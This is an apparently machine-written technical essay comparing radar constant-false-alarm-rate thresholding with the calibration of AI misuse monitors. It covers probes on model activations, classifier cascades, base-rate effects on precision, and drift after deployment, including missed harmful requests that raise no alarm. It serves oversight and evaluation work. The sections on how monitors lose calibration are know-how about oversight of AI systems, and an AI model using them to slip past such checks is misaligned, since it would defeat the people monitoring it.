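# Keeping deployed detectors calibrated when the background shifts: radar practice and AI monitoring

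## Detectors, thresholds, clutter and base rates

A detector gives each case a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Airport radars, intrusion alarms on computer networks and the monitors that AI companies run on their users' requests all work this way. A detector's targets are the things it is meant to find, such as aircraft, attacks or harmful requests. Everything else is background, and some of the background scores high too. Engineers choose a threshold by looking at how often a particular background crosses it. If the background changes and the threshold does not, the number of false alarms changes too, sometimes by a large factor. Radar engineers have worked on this problem for decades. It is newer for companies that monitor AI systems, and the question is how much of radar practice they can use.

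### Radar returns and clutter

A surveillance radar sweeps a narrow beam through a full circle, sending out pulses and receiving their echoes. An echo's delay gives the distance to the reflecting object, so the radar can divide the time after each pulse into short slices, each corresponding to a stretch of distance called a range cell. *Advances in Primary-Radar Technology* (Stone et al., 1989) describes the ASR-9, a radar that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then installing at more than 100 major airports. It has 960 range cells over 60 nautical miles in each of 256 beam positions. In every cell, a bank of filters sorts the echoes by how fast the reflecting object is approaching or receding. One turn of the antenna takes 4.8 seconds and produces more than 4 million filter outputs. The processor compares each output with a threshold and counts any that exceeds it as a detection.

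A single fixed threshold would be enough if aircraft appeared against an empty sky, but Rohling (1983), in *Radar CFAR Thresholding in Clutter and Multiple Target Situations*, notes that real targets practically never do. Ground, sea, rain, birds and buildings also send back echoes, and radar engineers call the unwanted ones clutter. Which echoes are unwanted depends on the purpose. On the ASR-9's separate weather channel, for example, controllers want to see storms. Clutter also varies by location. Muehe (1974), in *Digital Signal Processor for Air Traffic Control Radars*, divided the coverage of an earlier airport radar into 368,640 cells of range and direction, and reported that ground clutter varies appreciably from one cell to the next.

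No threshold separates targets from clutter perfectly. Birds and insects reflect on average about as much as a surface of 0.003 square metres, and aircraft about as much as one of 1 square metre, but both groups vary widely around their averages. Stone et al. plotted the two distributions for Burlington, Vermont, and found that they overlapped. Within the overlap, the strength of a single echo is not enough to tell a large bird from a small aeroplane, so a threshold placed there will miss some aircraft and let in some birds.

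### What an AI monitor does

An AI monitor does the same job on conversations. Some monitors are language models that read the exchange and return a suspicion score. Others are probes, small classifiers that read the monitored model's activations (the internal numbers it computes to produce each word). Probes need little extra computing because the model has already done most of it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes Google now runs on its Gemini models. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system can intervene instead of continuing the answer. The paper also tests a version with two thresholds. Scores below the lower one pass, scores above the upper one count as harmful, and exchanges that score in between go to a larger language model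 that takes more computing to run. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a similar cascade for Claude models, in which a probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier.

An alarm can harm the person who sets it off. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for developers who build on its models, the company may temporarily suspend access when suspicious activity exceeds defined thresholds. If a customer has not given its own users separate identifiers, the suspension can cover its whole organisation.

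A monitor's false alarm rate depends on what counts as one case. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by the information it receives, the points at which it scores, and the scoring rule. The number of scoring points directly affects false alarms. A monitor that made 1,000 independent checks in a session, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, would flag 63% of harmless sessions. Real checks are far from independent, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still rise with the number of checks. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe they built at the company Reflection AI that scores every token (a word or piece of a word). Some of the harmless coding sessions they tested it on ran to a million tokens. One false flag is enough to interrupt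 a session, so they set the probe's thresholds by counting flagged sessions.

### The rates and the formula that joins them

The false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of background cases that raise an alarm. Machine-learning researchers call it the false positive rate, and radar researchers often report it as a count per antenna rotation. The detection probability, *d*, also called recall, is the share of targets that raise an alarm. Raising the threshold lowers both *f* and *d*. Neither depends on how common targets are, because each is calculated from only one class of case.

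The base rate, *π*, is the share of all cases that are targets, also called prevalence. Precision is the share of alarms that are real targets, which is what the person working through a queue of alarms cares about. It depends on the other three:

precision = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

The numerator is the share of all cases that are targets and raise an alarm. The denominator is that share plus the share of all cases that are background and raise an alarm.

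Suppose a monitor with a detection rate *d* of 90% and a false alarm rate *f* of 0.1% screens a million requests, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. It catches 90 of the 100 harmful requests and raises about 1,000 false alarms on the 999,900 harmless ones. So 90 of roughly 1,090 alarms are real, a precision of 8%. If the false alarm rate drifts up to 0.5%, there are about 5,000 false alarms and precision drops below 2%. If the false alarm rate stays at 0.1% but harmful requests become ten times rarer, there are 9 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, and precision is under 1%.

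Catching more harmful requests raises precision very little. A monitor that caught all 100 would have a precision of 9% instead of 8%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to 47%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about attacks on computer networks and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor on a detector's performance.

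These error rates are realistic. Over a month of real traffic to one of its models, Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries. If 1 query in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught 90% of them, precision would be about 15%. The base rate in this calculation is an assumption. Because operators rarely know the true base rate, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range. Its own example uses the same *d* and *f* as the earlier example here, but with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, which gives a precision of 47.4%. A hundredfold drop in the base rate therefore takes the same detector from nearly half its alarms being real to fewer than one in a hundred.

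Targets are similarly rare in radar. Even when the ASR-9 is handling its capacity of 400 aircraft, there is only about one aircraft for every 10,000 filter outputs. Its designers aimed for 60 to 100 false alarms per turn after thresholding, or around 2 per 100,000 outputs, a fiftieth of the rate in the worked example. A tracking stage then removes detections that don't move from one turn to the next as an aircraft would, leaving about one false alarm per turn. Similarly, the second stage of an AI cascade works on a stream in which the first stage has already made targets much more common.

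Measured precision can be far worse than 8%. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites Yang and colleagues' study of a working security operations centre, where analysts watch an organisation's networks. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about two to thirteen, were true attacks. Precision depends heavily on what counts as a target. Another 27% of the alerts were failed attack attempts, so an analyst who wants to know about those would put precision at 27%. A further 49% were correct matches on activity that turned out to have a legitimate business reason.

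Test results tend to hide all this because test sets contain so many targets. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked AI agents. In the test sets that included both harmless and positive samples, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the total, and no evaluation varied that share. Their own detector had an AUROC of 0.879. (AUROC is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless case, and it does not depend on the base rate.) When attacks made up 2% of sessions, the detector's precision was 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for each true one. With the same error rates and attacks at 50% of sessions, the formula gives a precision of about 80%. Because misuse is rare in the world but not in benchmarks, Pramod and colleagues report recall at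 a fixed false alarm rate, which avoids the problem.

### What can change after deployment

The formula also helps in sorting out what goes wrong later. The table assumes that nobody touches the threshold.

| What changes | False alarm rate *f* | Detection probability *d* | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level of the background rises | rises | holds, or rises if background adds to the targets' own scores | falls |
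| The background's distribution changes shape, with more cases at the high end | rises, even if the average stays the same | holds | falls |
| The volume of traffic grows | holds | holds | holds, but there are more alarms to review |
| The base rate falls | holds | holds | falls |
| The targets change and score lower | holds | falls | falls, at most in proportion to *d* |

The first two rows are background shift, and rain can produce both. Its echoes add to the level, and they are also partly correlated from pulse to pulse, so summing several pulses smooths them less than it smooths random receiver noise. Muehe warned that a threshold set for noise gives a high false alarm rate in rain unless someone resets it. For an AI monitor, the usual cause of background shift would be a different mix of harmless users. Abbasi and colleagues held attacks at 2% and varied only the share of "hard negatives",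 harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. Precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%.

The standard radar method for handling a rising background is constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection, in which the threshold follows the background. This changes the first row of the table so that *f* stays constant and *d* falls instead, because weak targets no longer clear the higher threshold.

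Higher volume doesn't change the rates in the table, but it does produce more alerts, which may be too many for a review team of fixed size. Longer sessions raise the false alarm rate per session because they contain more scored points.

The last row is the easiest to miss in practice. With its thresholds fixed to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, the probe of Alfano and colleagues caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in their own test set and 78.7% of the harmful requests in an outside benchmark. (The comparison is a little loose because the passages came from long agent sessions, while the requests were isolated.) In the worked example, changing *d* from the first value to the second lowers precision only from 8.5% to 7.3%, which nobody reading the alarm queue would notice, but it triples the share of harmful requests that get through, from 7% to 21%. An operator can estimate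 precision by reviewing alarms, but missed targets raise no alarm, so finding them requires another source of information.

### Two meanings of "calibrated"

A threshold is calibrated if it produces the false alarm rate it was set for. Alfano and colleagues use the word in this sense, choosing thresholds so that at most 1%, or at most 5%, of harmless validation sessions would raise a flag. OpenAI seems to mean roughly the same thing when it cautions developers that its cybersecurity checks are "still being calibrated" and may flag legitimate work.

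Scores can also be calibrated as probabilities, which means that about 80% of the cases that receive 0.8 turn out to be targets, just as it should rain on about 80% of the days for which a forecaster gives an 80% chance. A detector can have either kind of calibration without the other. For example, squaring every score and the threshold leaves the alarms unchanged, but the scores are no longer calibrated probabilities.

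The Reflection AI probe's score lies between 0 and 1 and looks like a probability, but the training procedure gave harmful and harmless passages equal weight, as if half of all passages were harmful. If the score were a perfectly accurate probability for that mixture, a passage scoring 0.99 would have only about a 1% chance of being harmful in traffic where 1 passage in 10,000 is harmful.

A background shift can disrupt both kinds of calibration, but a base-rate shift disrupts only the probabilities. If harmful requests become ten times rarer, a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless sessions still flags 1% of them, but a case that the detector correctly scored at 50% before the change should now get a probability of about 9%.

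## Setting the threshold from neighbouring measurements

### Why a fixed threshold fails

Radar engineers can calculate how quickly a fixed threshold loses its calibration, because they often know what distribution the background follows. An echo from rain is the sum of reflections from a great many drops, which reach the receiver out of step and partly cancel. The receiver records that sum as two voltages, then squares them and adds the squares to get a power. When each voltage follows a normal distribution, as it also does for the random noise inside a receiver, the power follows an exponential distribution, which is the case Rohling analyses. The share of background cells whose power exceeds a level *t* is then

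exp(−*t*/*μ*)

where *μ* is the mean power of the background.

To get one false alarm per million cells, a designer has to set the threshold at 13.8 times the mean background, since exp(−13.8) is about one in a million. If the background doubles and the threshold stays fixed, the threshold is only 6.9 times the mean and the false alarm rate rises to one in a thousand. On a radar with 4 million filter outputs per turn, like the ASR-9, that increases false alarms from 4 per turn to 4,000. If the background halves instead, the threshold is 27.6 times the mean and the rate drops to one in a trillion, but the radar misses every echo between 13.8 and 27.6 times the new mean. A threshold of 13.8 times the new mean would catch those echoes and still give only one false alarm per million cells.

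A fixed threshold high enough for the worst storm would make the radar insensitive in clear air, where it has the best chance of detecting a small aircraft.

This mattered less when people did the detecting. TU Berlin's textbook chapter *Detection Theory for Radar* notes that an operator's eye adapts to changing noise on a display without special effort. Trunk's *Automatic Detection, Tracking, and Sensor Integration* reports that operators detect targets very accurately but tire quickly, and that studies found they could track only a few targets by hand. An automatic detector doesn't tire, but if its threshold is fixed, it can't adjust to changing noise as the eye does. In an earlier survey, *Noncoherent Detection*, Trunk warned that the false alarms from a fixed threshold would saturate the tracking computer and disrupt the whole system.

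Finn and Johnson (1968) published the standard remedy in *Adaptive Detection Mode*. They started from the same calculation with a stricter target. If the threshold is set for one false alarm in 100 million, doubling the background produces 10,000 times as many, typically more than the radar's data handling can take. Some radars already adjusted the threshold to the receiver's own noise, but they sampled that noise during the radar's dead time, when it was not listening for echoes, so the samples contained no echoes from rain. Finn and Johnson instead sampled the cells around the one under test, using the echoes of a single transmission, so that the samples included whatever clutter surrounded a possible target.

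### Cell-averaging CFAR, step by step

Engineers now call this method cell-averaging CFAR. *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025) describes it as one of the most popular CFAR detectors and the usual baseline for comparing others. In Rohling's notation it works as follows:

1. Take the power *Y* in one cell, the cell under test.
2. Skip the guard cells, which are the cells immediately on either side of it.
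3. Take *N* reference cells beyond the guard cells, usually half on each side, and calculate their mean power, *Z*.
4. Multiply *Z* by a constant *T*, chosen in advance from *N* and the desired false alarm rate.
5. Raise an alarm if *Y* is greater than *TZ*. Then move along by one cell and start again.

With 16 reference cells and a desired false-alarm rate of one in a million, *T* is 21.94. In a quiet area where the reference cells average 2 units of power, the threshold is about 44, so an echo of 60 raises an alarm. In a storm where they average 20, the threshold is about 439, so the same echo doesn't raise an alarm.

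Guard cells are left out of the background estimate because a strong echo can spill into the cells next to it. Without them, an aircraft's echo would raise its own background estimate and therefore the threshold it has to clear. Wireless Pi's tutorial *Cell Averaging CFAR (CA-CFAR)* compares two and eight guard cells per side on the same simulated signal. With two, energy from broad targets leaks into the reference cells and raises the threshold around those targets. TU Berlin's *CFAR Detection* gives typical figures of 2 to 4 guard cells and 8 to 32 reference cells on each side.

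*Description and Performance Evaluation of the Moving Target Detector* (Cartledge and O'Donnell, 1977) describes an airport-radar processor from MIT Lincoln Laboratory that skips the adjacent cells but includes the cell under test in its own average. Including that cell is harmless because it is equivalent to using the ordinary method with a larger multiplier. If an alarm requires *Y* to exceed a fixed fraction *c* of the total, including *Y*, then *Y* must exceed *c*/(1 − *c*) times the sum of the other cells.

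### Why the level of the background cancels

To find the right multiplier, we first treat *Z* as fixed. The chance that a background cell exceeds *TZ* is then exp(−*TZ*/*μ*). But *Z* varies randomly with the reference cells, so the false alarm rate *f* is the average of that expression over the distribution of *Z*.

Since *Z* is the sum of the reference powers *X*₁ to *X*ₙ divided by *N*, the exponential splits into a product of *N* factors, one for each reference cell:

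exp(−*TZ*/*μ*) = exp(−(*T*/*N*)*X*₁/*μ*) × … × exp(−(*T*/*N*)*X*ₙ/*μ*)

If the cells are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages. Now measure each cell's power in units of the mean, writing *u* for *X*/*μ*. Whatever *μ* is, *u* follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so each factor averages

∫ exp(−(*T*/*N*)*u*) exp(−*u*) d*u* = 1/(1 + *T*/*N*)

with *u* running from zero to infinity. Multiplying *N* such factors gives

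*f* = (1 + *T*/*N*)^(−*N*)

The mean *μ* has dropped out. If the rain becomes ten times as strong, the cell under test and its reference cells all rise tenfold, and the ratio between them has the same distribution as before. The radar never needs to know how strong the rain is. Solving for the multiplier gives

*T* = *N*(*f*^(−1/*N*) − 1)

As *N* grows, *f* approaches exp(−*T*), the formula for a fixed threshold against a known background. For a rate of one in a million, *T* approaches 13.8.

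Anyone copying the formula should check whether its multiplier applies to the mean of the reference cells or to their sum, because the multiplier for the sum has no leading *N*. TU Berlin's *CFAR Detection* defines *Z* as the mean but gives the multiplier for the sum. With 16 cells, this mismatch would set the threshold at 1.37 times the mean instead of 21.94 times, and about 27% of background cells would raise an alarm.

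Cartledge and O'Donnell tested the cancellation on their processor, which sets most of its 2.9 million thresholds per turn from neighbouring cells. The processor averages amplitudes instead of powers, which changes the multiplier but not the cancellation. They switched off the transmitter, disconnected the antenna, fed in receiver noise at a series of known levels and timed the false alarms with a stopwatch. At higher noise levels, the false-alarm rate agreed well with the theory, in which the rate doesn't depend on the noise level. The rate rose only when the noise fell below about three times the smallest step the digitiser could register, where rounding began to distort the numbers.

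The false alarm rate is constant only as an average over many sets of reference cells. If the estimate from one set is low, the chance of a false alarm can be well above the design figure. Neighbouring cells also share most of their reference data, so a low estimate lowers the threshold for a run of cells, and false alarms in that run are not independent. Finn and Johnson noted this dependence, which doesn't change the expected number of false alarms per turn.

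### The price of an estimated background

With 16 reference cells, limiting false alarms to one per million cells requires a threshold of 21.94 times the estimated mean. If the mean were known exactly, 13.8 times would be enough. The multiplier has to be larger because underestimating the mean adds more false alarms than overestimating it by the same amount removes. The mean of 16 exponential values typically misses the true mean by about 25%. With a multiplier of 13.8, an estimate 25% too low would make false alarms 32 times more likely, adding 31 per million cells. An estimate 25% too high would make them 32 times less likely, but that would remove less than one per million. Averaged over all possible estimates, a multiplier of 13.8 would give 47 false alarms per million cells.

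The higher threshold makes the radar somewhat less sensitive. Engineers call this CFAR loss and measure it by how much stronger a target's echo must be to make up for not knowing the background. They express it in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which 3 dB is about a doubling and 20 dB is a factor of 100. The losses below come from comparing Rohling's multipliers with the ideal 13.8. The last column shows how often the radar would detect an aircraft whose average echo is 20 dB above the background.

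| Reference cells *N* | Multiplier *T* for one false alarm in a million | CFAR loss | Detection probability at 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21.94 | 2.0 dB | 81% |
| 32 | 17.28 | 1.0 dB | 84% |
| 64 | 15.42 | 0.5 dB | 86% |
| Background known exactly | 13.8 | none | 87% |

The detection figures assume a fluctuating target. An aircraft reflects from many parts of its body, and the reflections add or cancel as it turns, so its echo varies a great deal from one look to the next. In the simplest model of this, the echo's power also follows an exponential distribution. If the target averages *S* times the background, the power in its cell averages (1 + *S*)*μ*, and the derivation above needs only that one change:

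*d* = (1 + *T*/(*N*(1 + *S*)))^(−*N*)

The drop in detection from 87% to 81% raises the share of missed looks from 13% to 19%, an increase of about half. The drop is larger for weaker targets. At 10 dB above the background, a detector given the true background level would find the target 28% of the time, and one estimating it from 16 reference cells would find it 15% of the time.

The same formula shows what happens if the background doubles, so that the 20 dB target is only 50 times as strong as its surroundings. With 16 reference cells, the detection probability falls from 81% to 65% and the false alarm rate stays at one in a million. A fixed threshold at 13.8 times the old mean would still detect the target in 87% of looks, but would produce a thousand times as many false alarms. Holding the false alarm rate steady is a sensible choice for a system whose tracking computer can handle only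 a limited number of detections, although cell averaging does not make the target easier to tell from the rain.

The loss grows as the required false alarm rate falls, because a small error in the estimate matters more when the threshold is further out in the tail. With 16 cells, the loss is 1.3 dB for a rate of one in 10,000, 2.0 dB for one in a million and 2.7 dB for one in 100 million. Designers choose the rate partly according to how many cells the radar tests. TU Berlin gives one in 10,000 as typical for car radars, which test around 10,000 cells in each frame and so produce about one false alarm per frame.

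### How many neighbours to use

In the table, more reference cells are always better. With 100 of them, the detection curves that Finn and Johnson calculated are essentially the same as for a known background. But a longer window reaches further from the cell under test, where the background may be different.

Each time the window moves by one cell, it takes in one new measurement and drops an old one. If the background jumps to a new level, the average therefore needs at least *N* steps to reach it fully. With a short window the average adjusts sooner, but the estimate is noisier and the threshold jitters. Wireless Pi shows both effects with 32 and 128 reference cells on each side. The longer window gives a much smoother threshold but may do worse where the clutter changes rapidly. For cell averaging, Rohling advises a compromise, with a window that is not too large compared with the smallest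 patch of clutter the radar has to suppress.

Cartledge and O'Donnell based the window length on the size of storms. Storms are rarely less than about a mile across, so the processor averages over half a mile on either side of the cell under test. At a sixteenth of a nautical mile per cell, that comes to 14 cells. With that many cells, the threshold for one false alarm in a million is about 2 dB higher than it would be for a known background. They reported only an inconsequential increase in the false alarm rate when rain came into the area.

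One way to gain measurements without using more distant cells is to sum several pulses in each cell before comparing the cells. In figures that Trunk reproduces for a detection probability of 90%, the loss from using ten reference cells is 3.5 dB with a single pulse but only 0.7 dB when the radar sums ten pulses. This improvement depends on the pulses being independent. Trunk warns that when they are not, as with rain echoes, a threshold based on the mean alone produces many false alarms.

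A detector can also use neighbours in two dimensions. *Doppler-Domain Respiratory Amplification for Semi-Static Human Occupancy Detection* (2026) describes an indoor radar for finding people who are barely moving. The radar arranges its measurements in a grid, for example of distance against speed, and surrounds each cell with a square window 29 cells wide. Removing the central 9-by-9 block as a guard leaves 760 reference cells. By the formula above, the loss at one in a million would be only 0.04 dB if all 760 were independent and shared the same background, but cells in such a large window are much less likely to share the same background.

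The Lincoln Laboratory processor instead sets a threshold for each speed filter by averaging neighbouring measurements from that filter alone. Rain raises the threshold only in the filters that contain it, so an aircraft moving at a different speed stays visible even if its echo is much weaker than the rain's total echo. Including neighbours from other speeds would have improved the estimate of the background in still air but made it worse in a storm.

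### What the reference cells must have in common

The formula for *T* guarantees the false alarm rate only if the reference cells have the same background as the cell under test, they contain no targets, and the background follows the assumed distribution. Using the method outside radar would require reference data that meet the same conditions.

Over short distances, it is often reasonable to treat the background as shared. Finn and Johnson considered a radar with cells 15 metres long, observing a point 30 kilometres away with 20 reference cells on each side. The furthest reference cells are 300 metres from the cell under test, or 1% of the range. Even if ground clutter weakens with the cube of distance, its strength there differs by only about 3% from its strength in the cell under test. Their general method requires only that the ratios between the backgrounds be known, because the designer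 can weight each cell to correct for a predictable trend. An unpredictable change, such as the edge of a storm inside the window, cannot be corrected this way and makes the threshold too low or too high.

Reference cells free of targets are easy to find when targets are rare. The ASR-9's rate is one aircraft per 10,000 filter outputs. If aircraft were scattered at random and each filled a single cell, a set of 16 reference cells would contain one about 0.16% of the time and a set of 760 about 7% of the time, which is another disadvantage of a large window. Aircraft are not scattered at random, however, and an aircraft among the reference cells raises the threshold and can cause the detector to miss another nearby.

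The radar measures only the mean of the background, so the assumed distribution determines the rest of the curve, including the far tail where the false alarms come from. If the real background has more very strong echoes than an exponential distribution with the same mean, the false alarm rate will be higher than the formula predicts. The derivation also assumes that the reference cells are independent of one another. *SA-GLRT-D* (2026) describes typical present-day detectors as estimating the background from a sliding window of cells that they treat as independent and identically distributed.

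Trunk mentions a safeguard that counts the threshold crossings on each turn of the antenna and raises the multiplier when there are too many. It works for any background distribution, as long as real targets make up a small share of the count. But it controls only the total for the whole turn, so a radar could stay within its overall false-alarm limit while most of its false alarms came from a single storm.

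## Reference data that cross a boundary or contain targets

Storms have edges and aircraft fly near one another, so reference cells often have a different background from the test cell or contain targets. Rohling compared detectors in three simulated situations: uniform clutter, a patch of clutter with edges, and two targets close together in range. Cell averaging is the best choice in uniform clutter but does badly in the other two situations.

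### At the edge of a storm

Suppose a radar sets its detection threshold from the mean of 16 reference cells and is testing the outermost cell of a storm. Eight of the reference cells are in rain and eight are in clear air. If the rain's echoes are 100 times as strong as the clear-air background, the clear cells add almost nothing to the sum, so the mean and the threshold are about half what they should be for a test cell in rain.

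The false alarm formula shows how much this matters. In uniform clutter, each of the 16 reference cells contributes a factor of 1/(1 + 21.94/16), or 1/2.37. At the edge, the factors for the eight clear cells are close to 1, which leaves

*f* ≈ (1 + 21.94/16)^(−8) ≈ 0.001

The false alarm rate has risen from one in a million to about one in a thousand. Half the factors have dropped out, so the new rate is the square root of the old one. This holds for any window length, so adding reference cells won't help. A designer who asks for one false alarm in 10,000 will get one in 100 at a strong edge. A weaker edge raises the rate less, from one in a million to about 4 in 10,000 if the rain is only 10 times as strong as clear air.

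A cell just outside the storm has the opposite problem. Its own background is clear air, but the eight reference cells in the rain raise the mean about fiftyfold. The radar then detects an aircraft averaging 20 dB above the clear-air background in about 0.1% of looks, compared with 81% when all the reference cells are in clear air.

Storms smaller than the window cause more false alarms than large ones. For example, a patch of rain seven cells long can cover the test cell, one guard cell on each side and two reference cells beyond each guard cell. Twelve of the 16 reference cells are then in clear air, and about 3% of the echoes at the centre of the patch raise alarms.

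Prastitis (1993), in *On adaptive censored CFAR detection*, credits Hansen and Sawyers with the usual remedy, greatest-of CFAR, which averages the two halves of the window separately and bases the threshold on the larger mean. Even in uniform clutter, the larger of two eight-cell means is on average 1.2 times the true mean, so the multiplier can be smaller than in cell averaging. Rohling gives a multiplier of 19.36 for 16 cells and a false-alarm probability of one in a million. The average threshold is then 23.16 times the background, against 21.94 for cell averaging, which reduces sensitivity by 0.24 dB. The loss falls to 0.16 dB with 32 cells and 0.10 dB with 64.

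At the edge of the storm, the larger mean almost always comes from the rainy half, so the clear half no longer drags the estimate down. The false alarm rate is

*f* ≈ (1 + 19.36/8)^(−8) ≈ 0.00005

That is about a twentieth of the rate for cell averaging, but still 50 times the design rate. The threshold now depends on an average of only eight cells, which needs a multiplier of 36.99 to hold the rate at one in a million. Greatest-of CFAR uses 19.36 because its multiplier is set for uniform clutter, where choosing the larger half raises the estimate.

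Greatest-of CFAR helps little with a small storm. When the seven-cell patch is centred on the test cell, both halves of the window are mostly clear air, and using the half with the higher average only lowers the false alarm rate from about 3% to about 2%. Rohling saw the same thing in simulation and attributed it to the symmetry. On the clear side of a large storm, greatest-of CFAR makes detection worse because it sets the threshold entirely from the rain. It detects the aircraft about 6 times in 100,000 looks, compared with once in a thousand for cell averaging.

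### Targets among the reference cells

Masking occurs when a target in a reference cell raises the threshold enough to hide another target in the test cell. In a window of otherwise uniform clutter, one of the 16 reference cells might contain a steady target 100 times as strong as the background. The other 15 cells contribute about 15 units to the sum and the target contributes 100, so the mean rises from 1 to about 7, and the threshold rises from 22 times the background to about 158 times. An equally strong echo from a second aircraft in the test cell would have cleared the old threshold easily, but it doesn't clear the new one.

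If two equal, steady targets lie in each other's windows, each faces a threshold higher than its own echo, however strong the echoes are. Each target adds a sixteenth of its power to the other's mean, and the multiplier of 21.94 raises that contribution to 21.94/16, or 1.37 times the target's power. Greatest-of CFAR is worse because it divides the target's power among eight cells instead of 16, so the threshold is at least 19.36/8, or 2.42 times the target's power. In Rohling's two-target simulation, greatest-of CFAR with 16 cells detected neither target at any amplitude.

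A longer window helps if the targets are equally strong. With cell averaging over 24 cells, the factor falls from 1.37 to 0.78, so two strong, equal targets can both be detected. But a target less than about 78% as strong as its neighbour will still be masked, and aircraft of different sizes routinely differ by more than that. Rohling concluded that adjusting the window length and the multiplier could reduce the problem but not solve it.

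He deliberately used steady echoes to separate masking from fluctuation. Real aircraft echoes fluctuate, so one of the pair is sometimes strong while the other is weak. For two aircraft that each average 20 dB above the background, cell averaging with 16 cells detects each one in 34% of looks, compared with about 80% for an aircraft alone. A radar would probably still find both within a few turns of the antenna.

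Trunk proposed smallest-of CFAR in 1978 to help radars separate closely spaced targets. It estimates the background from the smaller of the two half-window means, so a target in one half has no effect as long as the other half is clean. When the window contains one steady target at 100 times the background level, smallest-of CFAR detects a fluctuating 20 dB aircraft in 67% of looks, compared with 21% for cell averaging and 8% for greatest-of CFAR.

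The smaller mean tends to be too low, so this method needs a larger multiplier, about 41 for 16 cells and a false-alarm rate of one in a million. The smaller mean is also a noisier estimate. Prastitis puts the loss relative to cell averaging in uniform clutter at about 1 dB for a design false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, and it grows to about 1.8 dB for one in a million.

Smallest-of CFAR fails far more seriously at the edge of a storm. When the test cell is in rain and half the window is in clear air, it sets the threshold from the clear half. If echoes from the rain are 100 times as strong as those from clear air, about 67% of rain echoes in that position raise false alarms. Prastitis found that the false alarm rate approached one at a ratio of 1,000. *A Low-Complexity Radar Detector Outperforming OS-CFAR for Indoor Drone Obstacle Avoidance* (2021) describes the same trade-off for small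 indoor radars. Using the larger mean works well at clutter edges but misses targets when there are several, and using the smaller mean does the reverse.

Even against interfering targets, smallest-of CFAR works well only if the targets are all in the same half of the window, which is why Tonguz and Kassam (1990) left it out of the comparison in *The Variably Trimmed Mean CFAR Detector for Nonhomogeneous Background*. With one steady 20 dB target on each side, its probability of detecting the aircraft between them drops below 1%.

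### Ranking the cells instead of averaging them

Rohling's own remedy, ordered-statistic CFAR, replaces the mean with a ranked value. It sorts the *N* reference powers from smallest to largest, takes the *k*-th as its estimate of the background and multiplies it by a constant to set the detection threshold. With 16 cells and *k* = 12, the multiplier for one false alarm in a million is 20.9. An aircraft in one of the reference cells takes only the top place in the ranking, whether its echo is 100 or 100,000 times the background. The twelfth-ranked value then comes from 15 clean cells instead of 16, which raises it by about 14% on average, whereas an echo 100 times the background would raise the mean about sevenfold.

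The false alarm rate for a multiplier *T* is

*f* = *N*/(*N* + *T*) × (*N* − 1)/(*N* − 1 + *T*) × … × (*N* − *k* + 1)/(*N* − *k* + 1 + *T*)

Each factor comes from one step up the ranking. The smallest of *N* independent exponential values with mean *μ* is also exponential, with mean *μ*/*N*. The gap between the smallest and the next is exponential with mean *μ*/(*N* − 1), since *N* − 1 values remain, and so on. The *k*-th smallest value is therefore a sum of *k* independent gaps. As with cell averaging, the sum inside the exponential becomes a product, and *μ* cancels from every factor.

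Low ranks give poor estimates. The smallest of 16 cells is so often far below the true level that using it would require a multiplier of nearly 16 million. Even with the eighth-ranked value, the loss relative to cell averaging is 2.3 dB. The loss is smallest when *k* is about 7*N*/8, but lowering *k* to 3*N*/4 increases it very little. Rohling preferred 3*N*/4 in practice because a higher rank spreads the raised threshold further beyond the edges of a storm.

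A lower rank *k* also lets the method tolerate more targets, because it can handle up to *N* − *k* contaminated cells. *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors* (2017) describes choosing *k* to suit the expected number of interfering targets. A target often fills more than one cell, so Rohling advised making *N* − *k* at least twice a target's length in cells.

The detection rate falls steadily up to that limit and then drops sharply. With 16 cells and *k* = 12, the detector finds a fluctuating 20 dB aircraft in 77% of looks when the window contains no other targets. One strong, steady target in the window reduces that to 74%, and four reduce it to 54%. With five, the twelfth-ranked value comes from a target, and the detector almost never finds the aircraft.

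Tonguz and Kassam simulated the same limit with 24 cells, *k* = 21 and a design rate of one in a thousand. The target and the interfering targets each averaged 15 dB above the background. Three interfering targets were within the limit, and a fourth exceeded it.

| Detection probability | Three interfering targets | Four interfering targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered-statistic, *k* = 21 | 64% | 41% |
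| Cell averaging | 34% | 26% |
| Greatest-of | 28% | 22% |

The fall from 64% to 41% is less abrupt than the collapse in the 16-cell example because these interfering targets fluctuated, so one of the four was often too weak to matter.

In uniform clutter, ranking discards some information that averaging would use. With *k* = 3*N*/4, the loss relative to cell averaging is 0.93 dB for 16 cells, 0.63 dB for 24 and 0.48 dB for 32. Rohling nevertheless argued that ordered-statistic CFAR is superior even in uniform clutter, because it can use a longer window. Compared with averaging 16 cells, ranking 24 gives a slightly lower average threshold, and ranking 32 gives one 0.56 dB lower. This comparison is fair if storms keep the averaging window short. But if the clutter really is uniform, cell averaging could also use 32 cells, and its average threshold would again be lower.

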